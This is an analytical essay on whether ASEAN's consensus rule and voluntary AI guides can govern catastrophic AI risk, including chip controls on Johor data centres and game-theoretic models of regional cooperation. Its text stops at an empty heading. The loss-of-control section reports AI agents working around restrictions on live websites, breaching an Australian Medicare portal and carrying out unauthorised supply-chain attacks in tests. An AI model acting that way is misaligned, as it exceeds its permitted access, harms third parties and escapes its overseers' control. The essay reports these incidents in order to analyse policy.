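# Consensus-based, non-binding regional governance and catastrophic AI risk: the case of ASEAN

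## ASEAN, consensus and non-binding rules

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is an intergovernmental organisation of eleven states: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste and Vietnam. It was founded in August 1967 and deals with trade, security, health and the environment, among other areas. The chairman's statement of the October 2025 summit welcomed Timor-Leste as the eleventh member and encouraged it to continue acceding to the ASEAN treaties it had not yet joined (ASEAN, 2025).

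ASEAN has relied on guidance to govern artificial intelligence. It published the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (the 2024 Guide) in February 2024 and a supplement on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or sound, in January 2025 (the 2025 Expanded Guide). Every member had to accept the guides before ASEAN could issue them, but no member or company has to follow them. The ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE), which the leaders declared in October 2025, is also voluntary. Voluntary measures may be good enough for a chatbot that gives poor advice, but it is much less clear that they can cope with an AI system that helps someone make a weapon or shut down a power grid. Whether they can depends on how ASEAN makes decisions and what happens afterwards.

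### Who decides in ASEAN

The ASEAN Charter (ASEAN, 2007) is the organisation's constitution, signed in Singapore in November 2007 by the leaders of the ten states then in the association. It makes the summit of heads of state or government the "supreme policy-making body". The leaders meet twice a year and can call special meetings. A council of foreign ministers and three community councils, for political and security matters, the economy, and social and cultural affairs, sit below the summit. One level further down, ministers for single fields such as health, telecommunications or transnational crime meet to do most of the detailed work. AI does not fit neatly into any one of these fields. The summit can order ministers from different councils to meet on a subject that cuts across them, but someone has to get the subject onto the leaders' agenda first.

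The chair passes to a new country each year in alphabetical order, and the Philippines holds it in 2026. Under Article 32, the chair must ensure "an effective and timely response to urgent issues or crisis situations". It can offer its good offices and make other arrangements, but the article gives it no power to give orders to other members.

The Secretariat in Jakarta has even less power. Its head, the secretary-general, serves a single five-year term, monitors how far members have carried out ASEAN's agreements, and reports to the summit once a year. No article allows the secretary-general to inspect, instruct or penalise a member. All members pay the same annual contribution regardless of wealth, which tends to limit the budget to what the poorest will accept.

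Article 20 of the ASEAN Charter makes "consultation and consensus" the basic principle of decision-making. The Charter does not define consensus, but in practice a decision passes if no member objects, so each member holds a veto. Where consensus fails, the summit "may decide how a specific decision can be made", so the leaders could agree to take a vote. But the summit also works by consensus, so the government that blocked the decision can also block any other way of making it.

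The one real exception is a formula called "ASEAN Minus X", which lets willing members carry out economic commitments first while the rest join later. Members still need a consensus to use it, and a rule on the safety of AI models would not obviously count as an economic commitment.

A serious breach of the ASEAN Charter goes to the summit, where the accused government also has a seat. The Charter names no penalty and has no procedure for suspending or expelling a member. The parties to a dispute can try mediation, and the Charter provides for arbitration, but unresolved disputes also go to the summit, as do complaints that a member has ignored the outcome of a dispute.

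Article 2 of the ASEAN Charter includes the principle of non-interference, that members stay out of one another's internal affairs. People quote this principle more often than the others in the article. Members also accept "collective responsibility" for regional peace and security, and "enhanced consultations" on matters that seriously affect the common interest. They undertake to take no part in any activity, including the use of their territory, that threatens another member's sovereignty or its political and economic stability. The Charter does not rank these principles, so a government worried about a dangerous AI system in a neighbouring country could cite Article 2 to justify asking questions, and the neighbour could cite the same article to justify not answering.

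Critics have long blamed consensus and non-interference for ASEAN's weakness, but Angeles and Yusingco (2017), in *ASEAN Charter*, credit the two principles with the association's resilience. Its members include an absolute monarchy in Brunei, constitutional monarchies such as Malaysia, and republics such as Indonesia, and few of them would stay in an organisation that could outvote them or comment on how they govern. This is a fair account of why ASEAN has lasted, but it does not show whether ASEAN can prevent anything, because an organisation can survive for decades while requiring little of its members.

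### Agreed, binding, enforced

Three separate claims about ASEAN are easily confused: that it works by consensus, that its rules are voluntary, and that nobody follows them. Consensus is a procedure for agreeing on rules. A rule is binding if it creates a legal duty. Enforcement means checking whether states or companies follow the rule and penalizing those that do not.

Rules made by consensus can still be binding. The Charter is a treaty that every member had to ratify, and it binds them all. ASEAN still makes treaties by consensus. Its ministers signed a Digital Economy Framework Agreement on 14 November 2026, which is expected to enter into force in early 2027, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026). The members could have written a treaty on AI but chose to write guides instead.

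Scholars of international relations have a finer vocabulary for the legal side. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, measure how law-like an international rule is along three dimensions:

- **Obligation**: the rule legally binds states, so that a state injured by a breach can make a legal claim and seek reparation.
- **Precision**: the rule defines without ambiguity what conduct it requires, authorises or forbids.
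- **Delegation**: states have given third parties, such as courts or agencies, authority to interpret and apply the rule, to settle disputes and possibly to make further rules.

Obligation, precision and delegation are all matters of degree, and each can vary without the others. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise but delegates almost nothing. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War agreement on security in Europe, was moderately precise and explicitly non-binding. Europe's early competition law was binding but vague, and it worked because courts and officials had the authority to work out what it required over the years.

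That last case matters for ASEAN, which has no such courts. Abbott and colleagues point out that where delegation is weak, the states governed by a vague rule usually interpret it themselves. A government that has promised to "promote safe AI" can then declare that it has done so. But a vague rule can also be stricter than a precise one. Drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour may slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55.

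Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition. If a rule counted as law only when states obeyed it, nobody could test whether legal rules produce more obedience than voluntary ones. Delegation is also distinct from enforcement. A court can give a judgment that no one carries out, and states can punish each other without a court by withdrawing trade concessions or suspending aid. International agencies can deny assistance to violators or publicize their violations.

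Four instruments show how loosely agreement, legal force and enforcement can be linked. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a group of governments that sets standards against money laundering.

| Instrument | How agreed | Binding? | Enforced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Guide | Consensus of ASEAN members | No | No |
| ASEAN haze treaty (2002), on smoke from land and forest fires | Consensus of ASEAN members | Yes, on states that ratify it | No penalty for a breach |
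| FATF recommendations | Consensus of FATF members | No | Yes: reviews of each country, and public lists of those that fall short |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Votes in the European Parliament and among EU governments, with no single-state veto | Yes | Yes, in stages: regulators can fine companies |

ASEAN's members agreed to both the 2024 Guide and the haze treaty by consensus, but only the treaty creates legal duties. The FATF's recommendations are not legally binding, yet they give a finance minister more reason to worry than the haze treaty does, because a place on the FATF's public list can make foreign banks wary of the whole country. If ASEAN's approach to AI turns out to be too weak, each member's veto may therefore not be at fault. The members could keep the veto and still attach consequences to what they agree, provided that all of them agreed to the consequences.

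Harder law is not always better, and Abbott and colleagues do not claim that it is. They observe that states often use softer forms where norms are contested and governments guard their autonomy, as in ASEAN. Soft rules can also lead to binding ones. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was expressly aspirational, and a binding covenant on civil and political rights followed in 1966. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, similarly read the African Union's 2024 AI strategy as non-binding guidance that lays the foundation for a binding regional instrument. However, the human rights covenant took 18 years, which is a long time given how quickly AI develops.

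### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

The concern here is catastrophic harm from AI and the systems most likely to cause it. Most harms from AI, such as biased hiring software, deepfake scams and lost jobs, are serious but not catastrophic, and a country can usually correct its course after they occur.

The standard reference is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). More than thirty countries and international organisations, including Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore, nominated experts to advise on it. Its glossary describes frontier AI as particularly capable AI that matches or exceeds today's most advanced systems, so the term refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The glossary has no entry for catastrophic risk, but it defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Catastrophic AI risk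 here therefore means the chance that AI contributes to mass death, the collapse of vital systems or a lasting loss of human control. The report's evidence, all from before December 2025, supports three broad routes to such an outcome.

One catastrophic risk from AI is deliberate misuse. AI systems can supply expert-level laboratory instructions relevant to biological and chemical weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. AI also helps attackers find software flaws and write malicious code, which they can use against power, transport and other critical infrastructure. Few cyberattacks are catastrophic, but one that disabled a country's hospitals or electricity for weeks could be.

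Loss of control is the most disputed route. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts take outcomes as severe as human extinction seriously, while others find them implausible. Much of the disagreement is about which capabilities AI systems will acquire. Even a very uncertain risk can deserve preparation if the possible harm is large enough.

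The third route is the failure of vital systems, which can happen without malicious use or an AI system acting against its instructions. Applications in health care, finance, education and other sectors depend on a small number of models. A fault in one model can therefore appear in every application that depends on it, in many countries at once.

### Four tasks, and why catastrophe makes them harder

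An arrangement for governing these risks has to do four things, whoever runs it and whatever its legal form.

Regional governance of catastrophic AI risk has to prevent dangerous acts, so somebody must be able to stop a release, sale or deployment before harm occurs. In Southeast Asia, only national governments have that authority. Regional governance also has to pass on warnings, so that a government or company that learns of a dangerous flaw tells the others early and in enough detail for them to act. It has to respond in an emergency by isolating infected networks, keeping hospitals running on backup systems and bringing out stockpiled medicines. It also has to revise its rules in time. Some governments, for example, decide which models need extra scrutiny based on how much computing power was used to train them. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing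 power when it answers questions, so a threshold based on training alone may miss models that need scrutiny.

ASEAN faces all four tasks in other fields, from smoke to epidemics. Catastrophic AI risk makes each of them harder.

Safety rules mostly grow out of accidents. Investigators study a plane crash, and regulators change the rules to make later flights safer. This works only if the first failure is survivable and its cause can be fixed afterwards. If control over an AI system were lost for good, there would be no second attempt. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, already pose a milder version of this problem because nobody can recall them after release. Governments therefore have to act on limited evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules, while waiting for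 proof leaves people exposed. A consensus rule makes waiting more likely because one unconvinced member can hold up the rest.

Speed is another problem because the best models improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. Software crosses borders as fast as a network can carry it, and a fault in a shared model is already present everywhere the model is. ASEAN's leaders hold two regular meetings a year. They can hold a special one, but under the Charter the members must first agree on the venue.

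The harm also falls largely on other people. AI systems built in one country cause harm in others, and companies can move to wherever the rules are loosest. Suppose a safety measure costs one ASEAN member 5 units and spares each of the eleven members 1 unit of expected harm. The region gains 11 units, but the member that pays gains only 1, so it will refuse unless the others share the cost or put pressure on it. A voluntary rule does neither, and non-interference discourages the pressure. International coordination also has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues list some loss of sovereignty, less room to experiment with different rules, and negotiations that can take years. For ordinary AI harms, these drawbacks may well outweigh the benefits. The case for accepting them is strongest where one country's carelessness could kill a great many people in neighbouring countries.

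## Which causes of an AI catastrophe Southeast Asia can influence

Southeast Asian governments have little say over the early steps towards an AI catastrophe but much more over the later ones. No company in the region trains frontier models, but training a dangerous model is only the first step. Someone also has to store the model, release it and let people use it. Then a user has to misuse it or the model has to malfunction, the damage has to spread, and the response has to fall short.

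| Step | Who controls it | What a Southeast Asian government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Developers, mostly American and Chinese, and governments that control the supply of chips | Set conditions for local data centres |
| Guarding its weights | The developer and every data centre that holds a copy | Set and inspect security standards |
| Releasing it | The developer and its home government | Very little |
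| Giving users access | The developer or a cloud company; nobody, if the weights are open | Set conditions for sale and for government purchases |
| Misuse or malfunction | The user, or the organisation that runs the system | Police misuse; limit what AI may operate in vital systems |
| Spread across borders | Operators of networks and shared software | Make operators fix flaws and isolate infected systems |
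| Response | National governments | Act directly, and help neighbours |

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* that each party's responsibility for AI risks should reflect its actual control over models, permissions and applications, what it knows, and its ability to respond. By that standard, the government of a country without AI developers still has duties, including some that concern the computers foreign developers use.

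### Training and the data centres of Johor

American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the leading models, and Chinese companies train the strongest open-weight ones. According to Okolo and Raji, the United States also has almost half of the world's data centres, and together with China it holds about 84% of AI patents.

Southeast Asia contributes buildings, electricity and chips to AI development. Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, had 1,110 megawatts of data centre capacity operating by November 2026. Only Tokyo and Singapore had more in the Asia-Pacific region, according to AsiaOne's *Johor's data centre surge unsettles Iskandar Puteri residents, some consider selling homes* (2026). Malaysia as a whole has approved 117 projects, which could draw up to 23,500 megawatts. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing brought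 in RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all the investment that Malaysia approved.

Much of this capacity may never be built. *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031* (Stan, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Arizton of only 6,000 megawatts of planned capacity for the whole region, which is still about four times what the region runs today.

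The United States has barred Chinese companies from importing its most advanced chips since 2022, and a number of them reportedly rented computing power in Southeast Asia instead. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a Johor data centre for Alibaba. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, diverted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies evading export controls.

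A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close the rental route. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), companies need a US licence to ship or transfer advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing power to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

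Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that "significant" begins at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip power. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores a little under 16,000, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, far fewer than a developer needs to train a frontier model. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among linked data centres, because the rule adds the data centres' capacity together. The rule also covers chips that an operator already owns and later turns over to a restricted customer.

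The rule has three consequences for hosts in the region. Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. Sellers need a separate licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the recipient is American-owned and the seller meets reporting requirements. A government that tolerates evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip controls on its whole country.

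The day before the rule took effect, Malaysia's trade minister told data centre operators to comply with it, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). A property consultant told Mustaffa that projects dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding, and a former project manager thought that up to half of the region's signed future capacity "may not happen". The former manager is a single anonymous source and his figure is a guess, but it is plausible that some of the capacity won't be built.

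American controls have had gaps before. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies may have obtained advanced chips without the required licences, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, after Washington announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce an earlier worldwide regulation. In May 2026 the bureau issued guidance clarifying that these companies had needed licences all along.

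The November rule also governs who uses the chips much more than what they do with them. An American company can still train a model in Johor without showing anyone that the model is safe. Malaysia could add that condition itself. It could require operators to report very large training runs, admit inspectors and keep a way to shut a run down. Malaysia said on 12 November that it was considering a law to oversee data centres and the use of high-performance chips, according to the Korean news report *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026). A developer who dislikes Malaysia's conditions can build in Thailand or Indonesia instead, but common conditions across ASEAN would weaken the threat to leave.

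### Guarding, releasing and selling models

Data centres matter for safety even if they only run models and don't train them. To run a model in a Johor data centre, a company has to load a copy of the model's weights, its trained parameters, onto machines there. Anyone who steals the weights has the model and can try to remove its safeguards. Host governments can set security standards for the buildings, staff and networks. They should not rely on American export controls to protect the weights, because the November rule formally abolished an export category for model weights, part of the earlier regulation that the United States had never enforced.

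Southeast Asia has the least influence over the release of a model. The developer decides whether to release it, and most limits on that decision are voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. They also find that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish tests from real use. Singapore's national AI safety institute can examine models, but it depends on developers for access to unreleased ones.

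Australia also has no frontier developer, but its government plans to bring safety standards before parliament in early 2027. The standards would require companies to allow independent evaluations of their models and keep the models secure throughout development. At the ASEAN summit in November 2026, the Australian prime minister also offered to work with the association on AI safety standards, although The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026) found his remarks short on detail about money or implementation. Southeast Asian governments could likewise require companies to meet such standards before selling in their markets.

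Such conditions work best for models that run on the developer's own servers, since the developer can block a user or withdraw the service. They have little effect on open-weight models.

### Misuse

The clearest recent evidence on misuse concerns hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can break into them unaided. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December, two OpenAI models had completed a much harder simulation.

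The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the harder network as having stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models got in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

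The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A criminal with an ordinary account could not expect the same results against a well-defended bank. However, many hospitals and local governments are not well defended, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

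The safeguards matter less once open-weight models catch up, because users can remove safeguards from those models. The Decoder, citing another study by the AI Security Institute, reports that open models trail the leading closed ones by about seven months on the easier network, which Mythos Preview completed in April. If the same lag held for the harder network, anyone could download a model of Astra's ability around the middle of 2027. The institute cautions that this lag does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps. Attempts are already cheap, though they do not always succeed. A long test run on the easier network cost about $85 with a recent Anthropic model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model.

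The institute also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and newer models have exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Even at the February rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year and more than doubles in the six months between regular ASEAN summits.

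Southeast Asian governments can give cyberattackers fewer easy targets by making the operators of power grids and hospitals fix known security flaws quickly. They can also prosecute attackers on their territory, though they cannot remove AI models' ability to help with attacks. For biological weapons, they can control physical access, for example by licensing laboratories and checking who orders dangerous materials.

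### Loss of control

Unlike misuse, loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm. The evidence for it is more ambiguous, but now includes incidents outside the laboratory.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026). In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government learned of it only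 in September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026).

Outside testers have seen similar behaviour. The AI Security Institute found in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It has also published an incident report on an agent's unauthorised behaviour during one of the institute's routine hacking tests.

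People could still stop the agents in the developers' cases, so these incidents fall well short of the scenario that worries Bengio and colleagues. They are evidence that agents sometimes exceed their instructions on live systems, and the Medicare case shows that the victim can be a country that did not help build the model. No one yet knows whether more capable agents would exceed their instructions in ways that people cannot reverse. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh likewise write that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are not understood well enough.

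The remedies also differ from those for misuse. Limiting what an agent can access helps when it exceeds its instructions, whereas arresting criminals does not. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend that, where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, operators test for dangerous capabilities before deployment and keep the means to take over, roll back or shut down the system. An electricity regulator in Jakarta or Manila can require a grid company to do both, whoever built the model.

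### Spread and response

Once harm is under way, national governments hold most of the practical power to respond. Malaysia used some of this power on 24 November 2026, shortly after the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on a trade blacklist. Malaysia's investment authority was told to notify data centres that they should not host, lease space to or serve any of the seven companies. A government facing a dangerous AI system might have to give data centres a similar instruction more quickly.

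It would also need to know where the system was running. In the Megaspeed affair, Washington supplied the names. A few days earlier, Malaysia's trade minister had said that he had no evidence of illegal re-exports and wanted to see shipping manifests first, because "we cannot simply accuse". Few governments have a reliable way to collect such information about AI. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries, using public documents up to August 2026, and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

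### Whether there is anything to govern

Southeast Asia has no frontier developers, so it has almost no training or release of frontier models to govern. Hosting data centres gives it some influence, but this depends partly on the United States, which must approve the chips, and on developers, who can take their next project elsewhere. Developers cannot easily move a finished data centre, so the region's influence grows once one is built, but it also becomes more awkward to use. Hsiao (2026), in *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands*, cites a forecast by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that data centres could take about 40% of Johor's electricity by 2035, and a state government may hesitate to offend customers of that size.

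Market access also gives Southeast Asian governments limited leverage, because a developer can skip a small country whose conditions it dislikes, and open-weight models arrive regardless. But these governments can directly influence how AI is deployed in vital systems and how their countries respond to emergencies. For example, a health ministry that lets an agent change prescriptions without supervision is making a decision about AI safety that the developer did not make for it.

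But the late steps cannot make up for failure in the early ones. Backup generators and trained emergency teams can keep a cyberattack from becoming a catastrophe, but they would do little against an AI system that had permanently escaped human control. For the most extreme risks, Southeast Asia depends heavily on what developers and their home governments do. Its own governments have most influence over disasters that can still be contained.

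### Weakest links, total effort and best shots

Some of these tasks need every ASEAN member to take part, while others need only one capable member to act for everybody. *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes such cases by how individual efforts combine to produce a public good, a benefit that nobody can be excluded from. In one example, each landowner on a low, circular island builds a stretch of sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so everyone's safety depends on the height of that stretch.

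If the efforts of the eleven members are q₁ to q₁₁, the result Q can depend on them in three ways:

- Weakest link: Q = min(q₁, …, q₁₁). The least effort sets the result.
- Total effort: Q = q₁ + … + q₁₁. Every contribution counts, and one member can make up for another.
- Best shot: Q = max(q₁, …, q₁₁). Only the greatest effort matters.

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Scott Barrett applied the same distinction to global problems. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem because the virus could return from the last country that had it. Cutting greenhouse gases depends on the combined effort of all countries, and deflecting an asteroid would take only one successful mission.

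Guarding model weights is a weakest-link task if several countries hold copies of the same model, because a thief needs to steal only one copy. Controlling chip smuggling is close to a weakest-link task, because smugglers look for the easiest port. Fixing vulnerable computers depends mostly on total effort, because each repaired hospital network reduces the damage and leaves attackers fewer machines to use against others. Finding a dangerous flaw in a model is a best-shot task. If Singapore's institute finds the flaw and shares it, Laos does not need its own institute, although somebody in Laos still has to act on the warning.

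Incentives also differ by type of task. In a total-effort task, each country is tempted to let the others do the work. In a best-shot task, the one capable country may keep its result to itself or never try. In a weakest-link task, a country that slacks also loses its own protection, so unwillingness is often a smaller problem than lack of money or skill. Richer members then have a selfish reason to help poorer ones.

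A weakest-link task is demanding even when each state is likely to succeed. Suppose that each of the eleven states has a 0.95 probability of securing its data centres, independently of the others. The probability that all eleven are secure is then 0.95¹¹, or about 0.57, which leaves a 43% chance of at least one failure. Raising the joint probability of success to 0.95 would require each state to reach about 0.995. If only four states held copies of the weights, the probability that all four were secure would be higher, at 0.95⁴, or about 0.81.

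If one of the eleven states is much weaker, at 0.5, while the other ten stay at 0.95, the joint probability falls to 0.30. Raising the weak state to 0.95 brings it back to 0.57, whereas raising one of the strong states to 1 brings it only to 0.32.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent. Often they are not, because data centres in different countries may use the same software or contractor. In the extreme case, one shared flaw causes every failure, so either all eleven are secure or none is. The probability that all are secure then rises to 0.95, but the probability that all eleven fail together also rises, from practically zero to 0.05. Shared failures may be better than independent ones when the risk is stolen weights, since the first theft does most of the damage, but they are much worse when the risk is an attack on hospitals, because no neighbour is left with working systems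 and staff to spare.

The assumption of independence also fails when attackers choose their targets. If Singapore improves its security, a thief who can study all eleven countries may choose a less protected data centre elsewhere. Each state's 0.95 is then not fixed, because it depends on how well its neighbours protect themselves.

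## How consensus shapes the content and timing of a rule

A common security standard is the obvious response if thieves look for the least protected data centre in Southeast Asia. ASEAN can issue such a standard only if no member objects, which affects how strict it will be and when it will appear.

### From a proposal to a text

ASEAN has no single legislative procedure, but most of its texts on AI go through the same steps. A government, often the ASEAN chair, proposes a project. Officials from the member states work out the details in the ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance. Senior digital officials review the draft, the digital ministers approve it, and the leaders adopt the few texts that seem important enough for a summit. Every member state is represented at each level, so any of them can object at any step.

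The chair has the most influence at the start, because it chooses which projects get attention that year. Malaysia made ASEAN AI SAFE one of its economic priorities for 2025. The Philippines preferred to help small businesses use AI, and in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao (2026), announced a leaders' declaration on this for November 2026. Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026) reports that Singapore received the 2027 chairmanship at the close of the summit. Singapore plans to continue helping small firms, according to *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026). These are sensible priorities for developing economies. But even if no government ever votes against containing dangerous models, the issue could wait years for a chair that cares about it.

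A reluctant member of the working group can ask for softer wording instead of opposing a draft. For example, it can ask to change "must" to "should", or to limit a duty to report incidents to those that each government considers significant. The other members have a good reason to agree, because if they refuse, the reluctant member could block the whole text.

Senior officials can send a draft back or say that they need instructions from their capitals. The digital ministers meet about once a year, so even a short delay at this level can set a draft back by a year, unless the ministers approve it between meetings. They adopted ASEAN's *2024 Singapore Declaration* (2024) on 2 February 2024, ASEAN's *2025 Bangkok Digital Declaration* (2025) on 17 January 2025 and ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026) on 16 January 2026.

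The leaders can give a text prestige while leaving the difficult parts for later, as they did with ASEAN AI SAFE. The digital ministers endorsed the project in January 2025, and Malaysia's digital ministry then did a feasibility study and consulted the other members, according to *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025) by MyDIGITAL, a Malaysian government agency. The leaders adopted the declaration on 26 October. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* explains that they left the ministers to decide how the network would operate and who would pay for it, and that Malaysia still had to submit a formal proposal. A government could therefore support the network in October and argue about funding later.

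Governments must also ratify treaties after signing them. ASEAN's members signed an extradition treaty in Manila on 14 November 2025. Six months later, ASEAN (2026) was still awaiting the ratifications needed to bring it into force. Indonesia did not ratify the 2002 haze treaty until 2014.

### The least ambitious programme

In a 1980 book about north-east Atlantic fisheries, the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal described how consensus affects a rule's content. His "law of the least ambitious programme" holds that if all the important parties must agree, and they consider a measure only on its own merits, they will do no more than the least enthusiastic party accepts. In *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, Hovi and Sprinz identify three assumptions behind the law: a decision needs the consent of every state it applies to, governments weigh the consequences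 they expect, and each government cares only about its own gains and losses.

Suppose that ASEAN's members are discussing a security standard for data centres, on a scale from 0 (no rule) to 10 (licences and frequent inspections). Each government would like the standard to be as strict as possible up to its own limit, and rejects anything stricter. The eleven invented limits are:

1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8, 9

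Each government accepts any standard up to its limit and rejects anything stricter. Under consensus, the strictest possible standard is therefore 1, the lowest limit. Under majority voting it is 4, the median member's limit, because seven governments accept 4 and only five accept 5. If the five strictest members go ahead without the rest, they can agree on 5.

| How members agree | Strictness | Members covered | Strictness × members |
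|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Eight votes out of eleven | 3 | 11 | 33 |
| Six votes out of eleven | 4 | 11 | 44 |
| The five strictest members alone | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| The seven members that accept 4 | 4 | 7 | 28 |

The last column is a crude measure of total effort. It assumes that every government complies, which makes majority voting look more effective than it is. Four governments would have voted against a standard of 4, and ASEAN has no way to make them follow it. If all four ignored it, the total would fall from 44 to 28, which the seven willing members could have achieved without a vote.

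The best arrangement also depends on the task. If the aim is to repair vulnerable hospital computers, where each country's contribution adds to the total, either coalition does more than twice as much as all eleven members do at a strictness of 1. If the aim is to protect copies of a model's weights, a thief can target a country outside the coalition, so even a weak standard that covers every member may be worth having, though at a strictness of 1 it may not stop the thief either.

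The political scientist George Tsebelis offers a broader account in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is anyone whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. As Hovi and Sprinz summarise the theory, adding a veto player can make change harder but never easier. Change also becomes harder as the players' preferences diverge. As ASEAN's eleventh member, Timor-Leste can weaken a common rule if it is more reluctant than the other ten, but its vote makes no difference if it is keener.

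Underdal's law and veto-player theory give similar predictions for a new rule, but their predictions can differ once a rule exists. Underdal assumed that if talks fail, each state decides for itself. Often the existing rule stays in force instead, and then a veto protects it. In 1996 and 1997, Britain proposed limits on the powers of the European Court of Justice. The change required unanimity, which Britain could not get, so the more ambitious existing arrangement survived.

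If ASEAN ever adopted a strict and binding AI rule, a single member could likewise stop the others from weakening it. But a member could also block updates to a rule that had gone out of date, such as a threshold based on the computing power used in training. This is a serious drawback because AI changes so fast. It matters less for a voluntary guide, since governments can ignore the outdated parts.

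### The odds of agreement, and the wait

In practice, nobody knows every government's limit in advance. Suppose that each of the eleven members accepts a given draft with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept it is 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31. If eight votes were enough, the chance would be

Σ C(11, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 8 to k = 11,

which is about 0.98. Even allowing one member to object would raise the chance from 0.31 to 0.70. To reach 0.9 under consensus, each member would have to be about 99% likely to accept.

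Governments talk to one another and watch what their neighbours do, so their decisions are not independent. Few ASEAN texts fail when they reach the leaders, because officials remove the disputed parts beforehand. The figure of 0.31 is therefore closer to the chance that an ambitious draft survives intact than to the chance that ASEAN publishes something.

Consensus affects waiting times in much the same way. Suppose each government takes two months on average to clear a draft at home, and these times vary independently and have a long tail (an exponential distribution). The eighth approval arrives after about 2.4 months on average and the eleventh after about 6, so most of the wait is for the last three governments.

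### What can move a reluctant member

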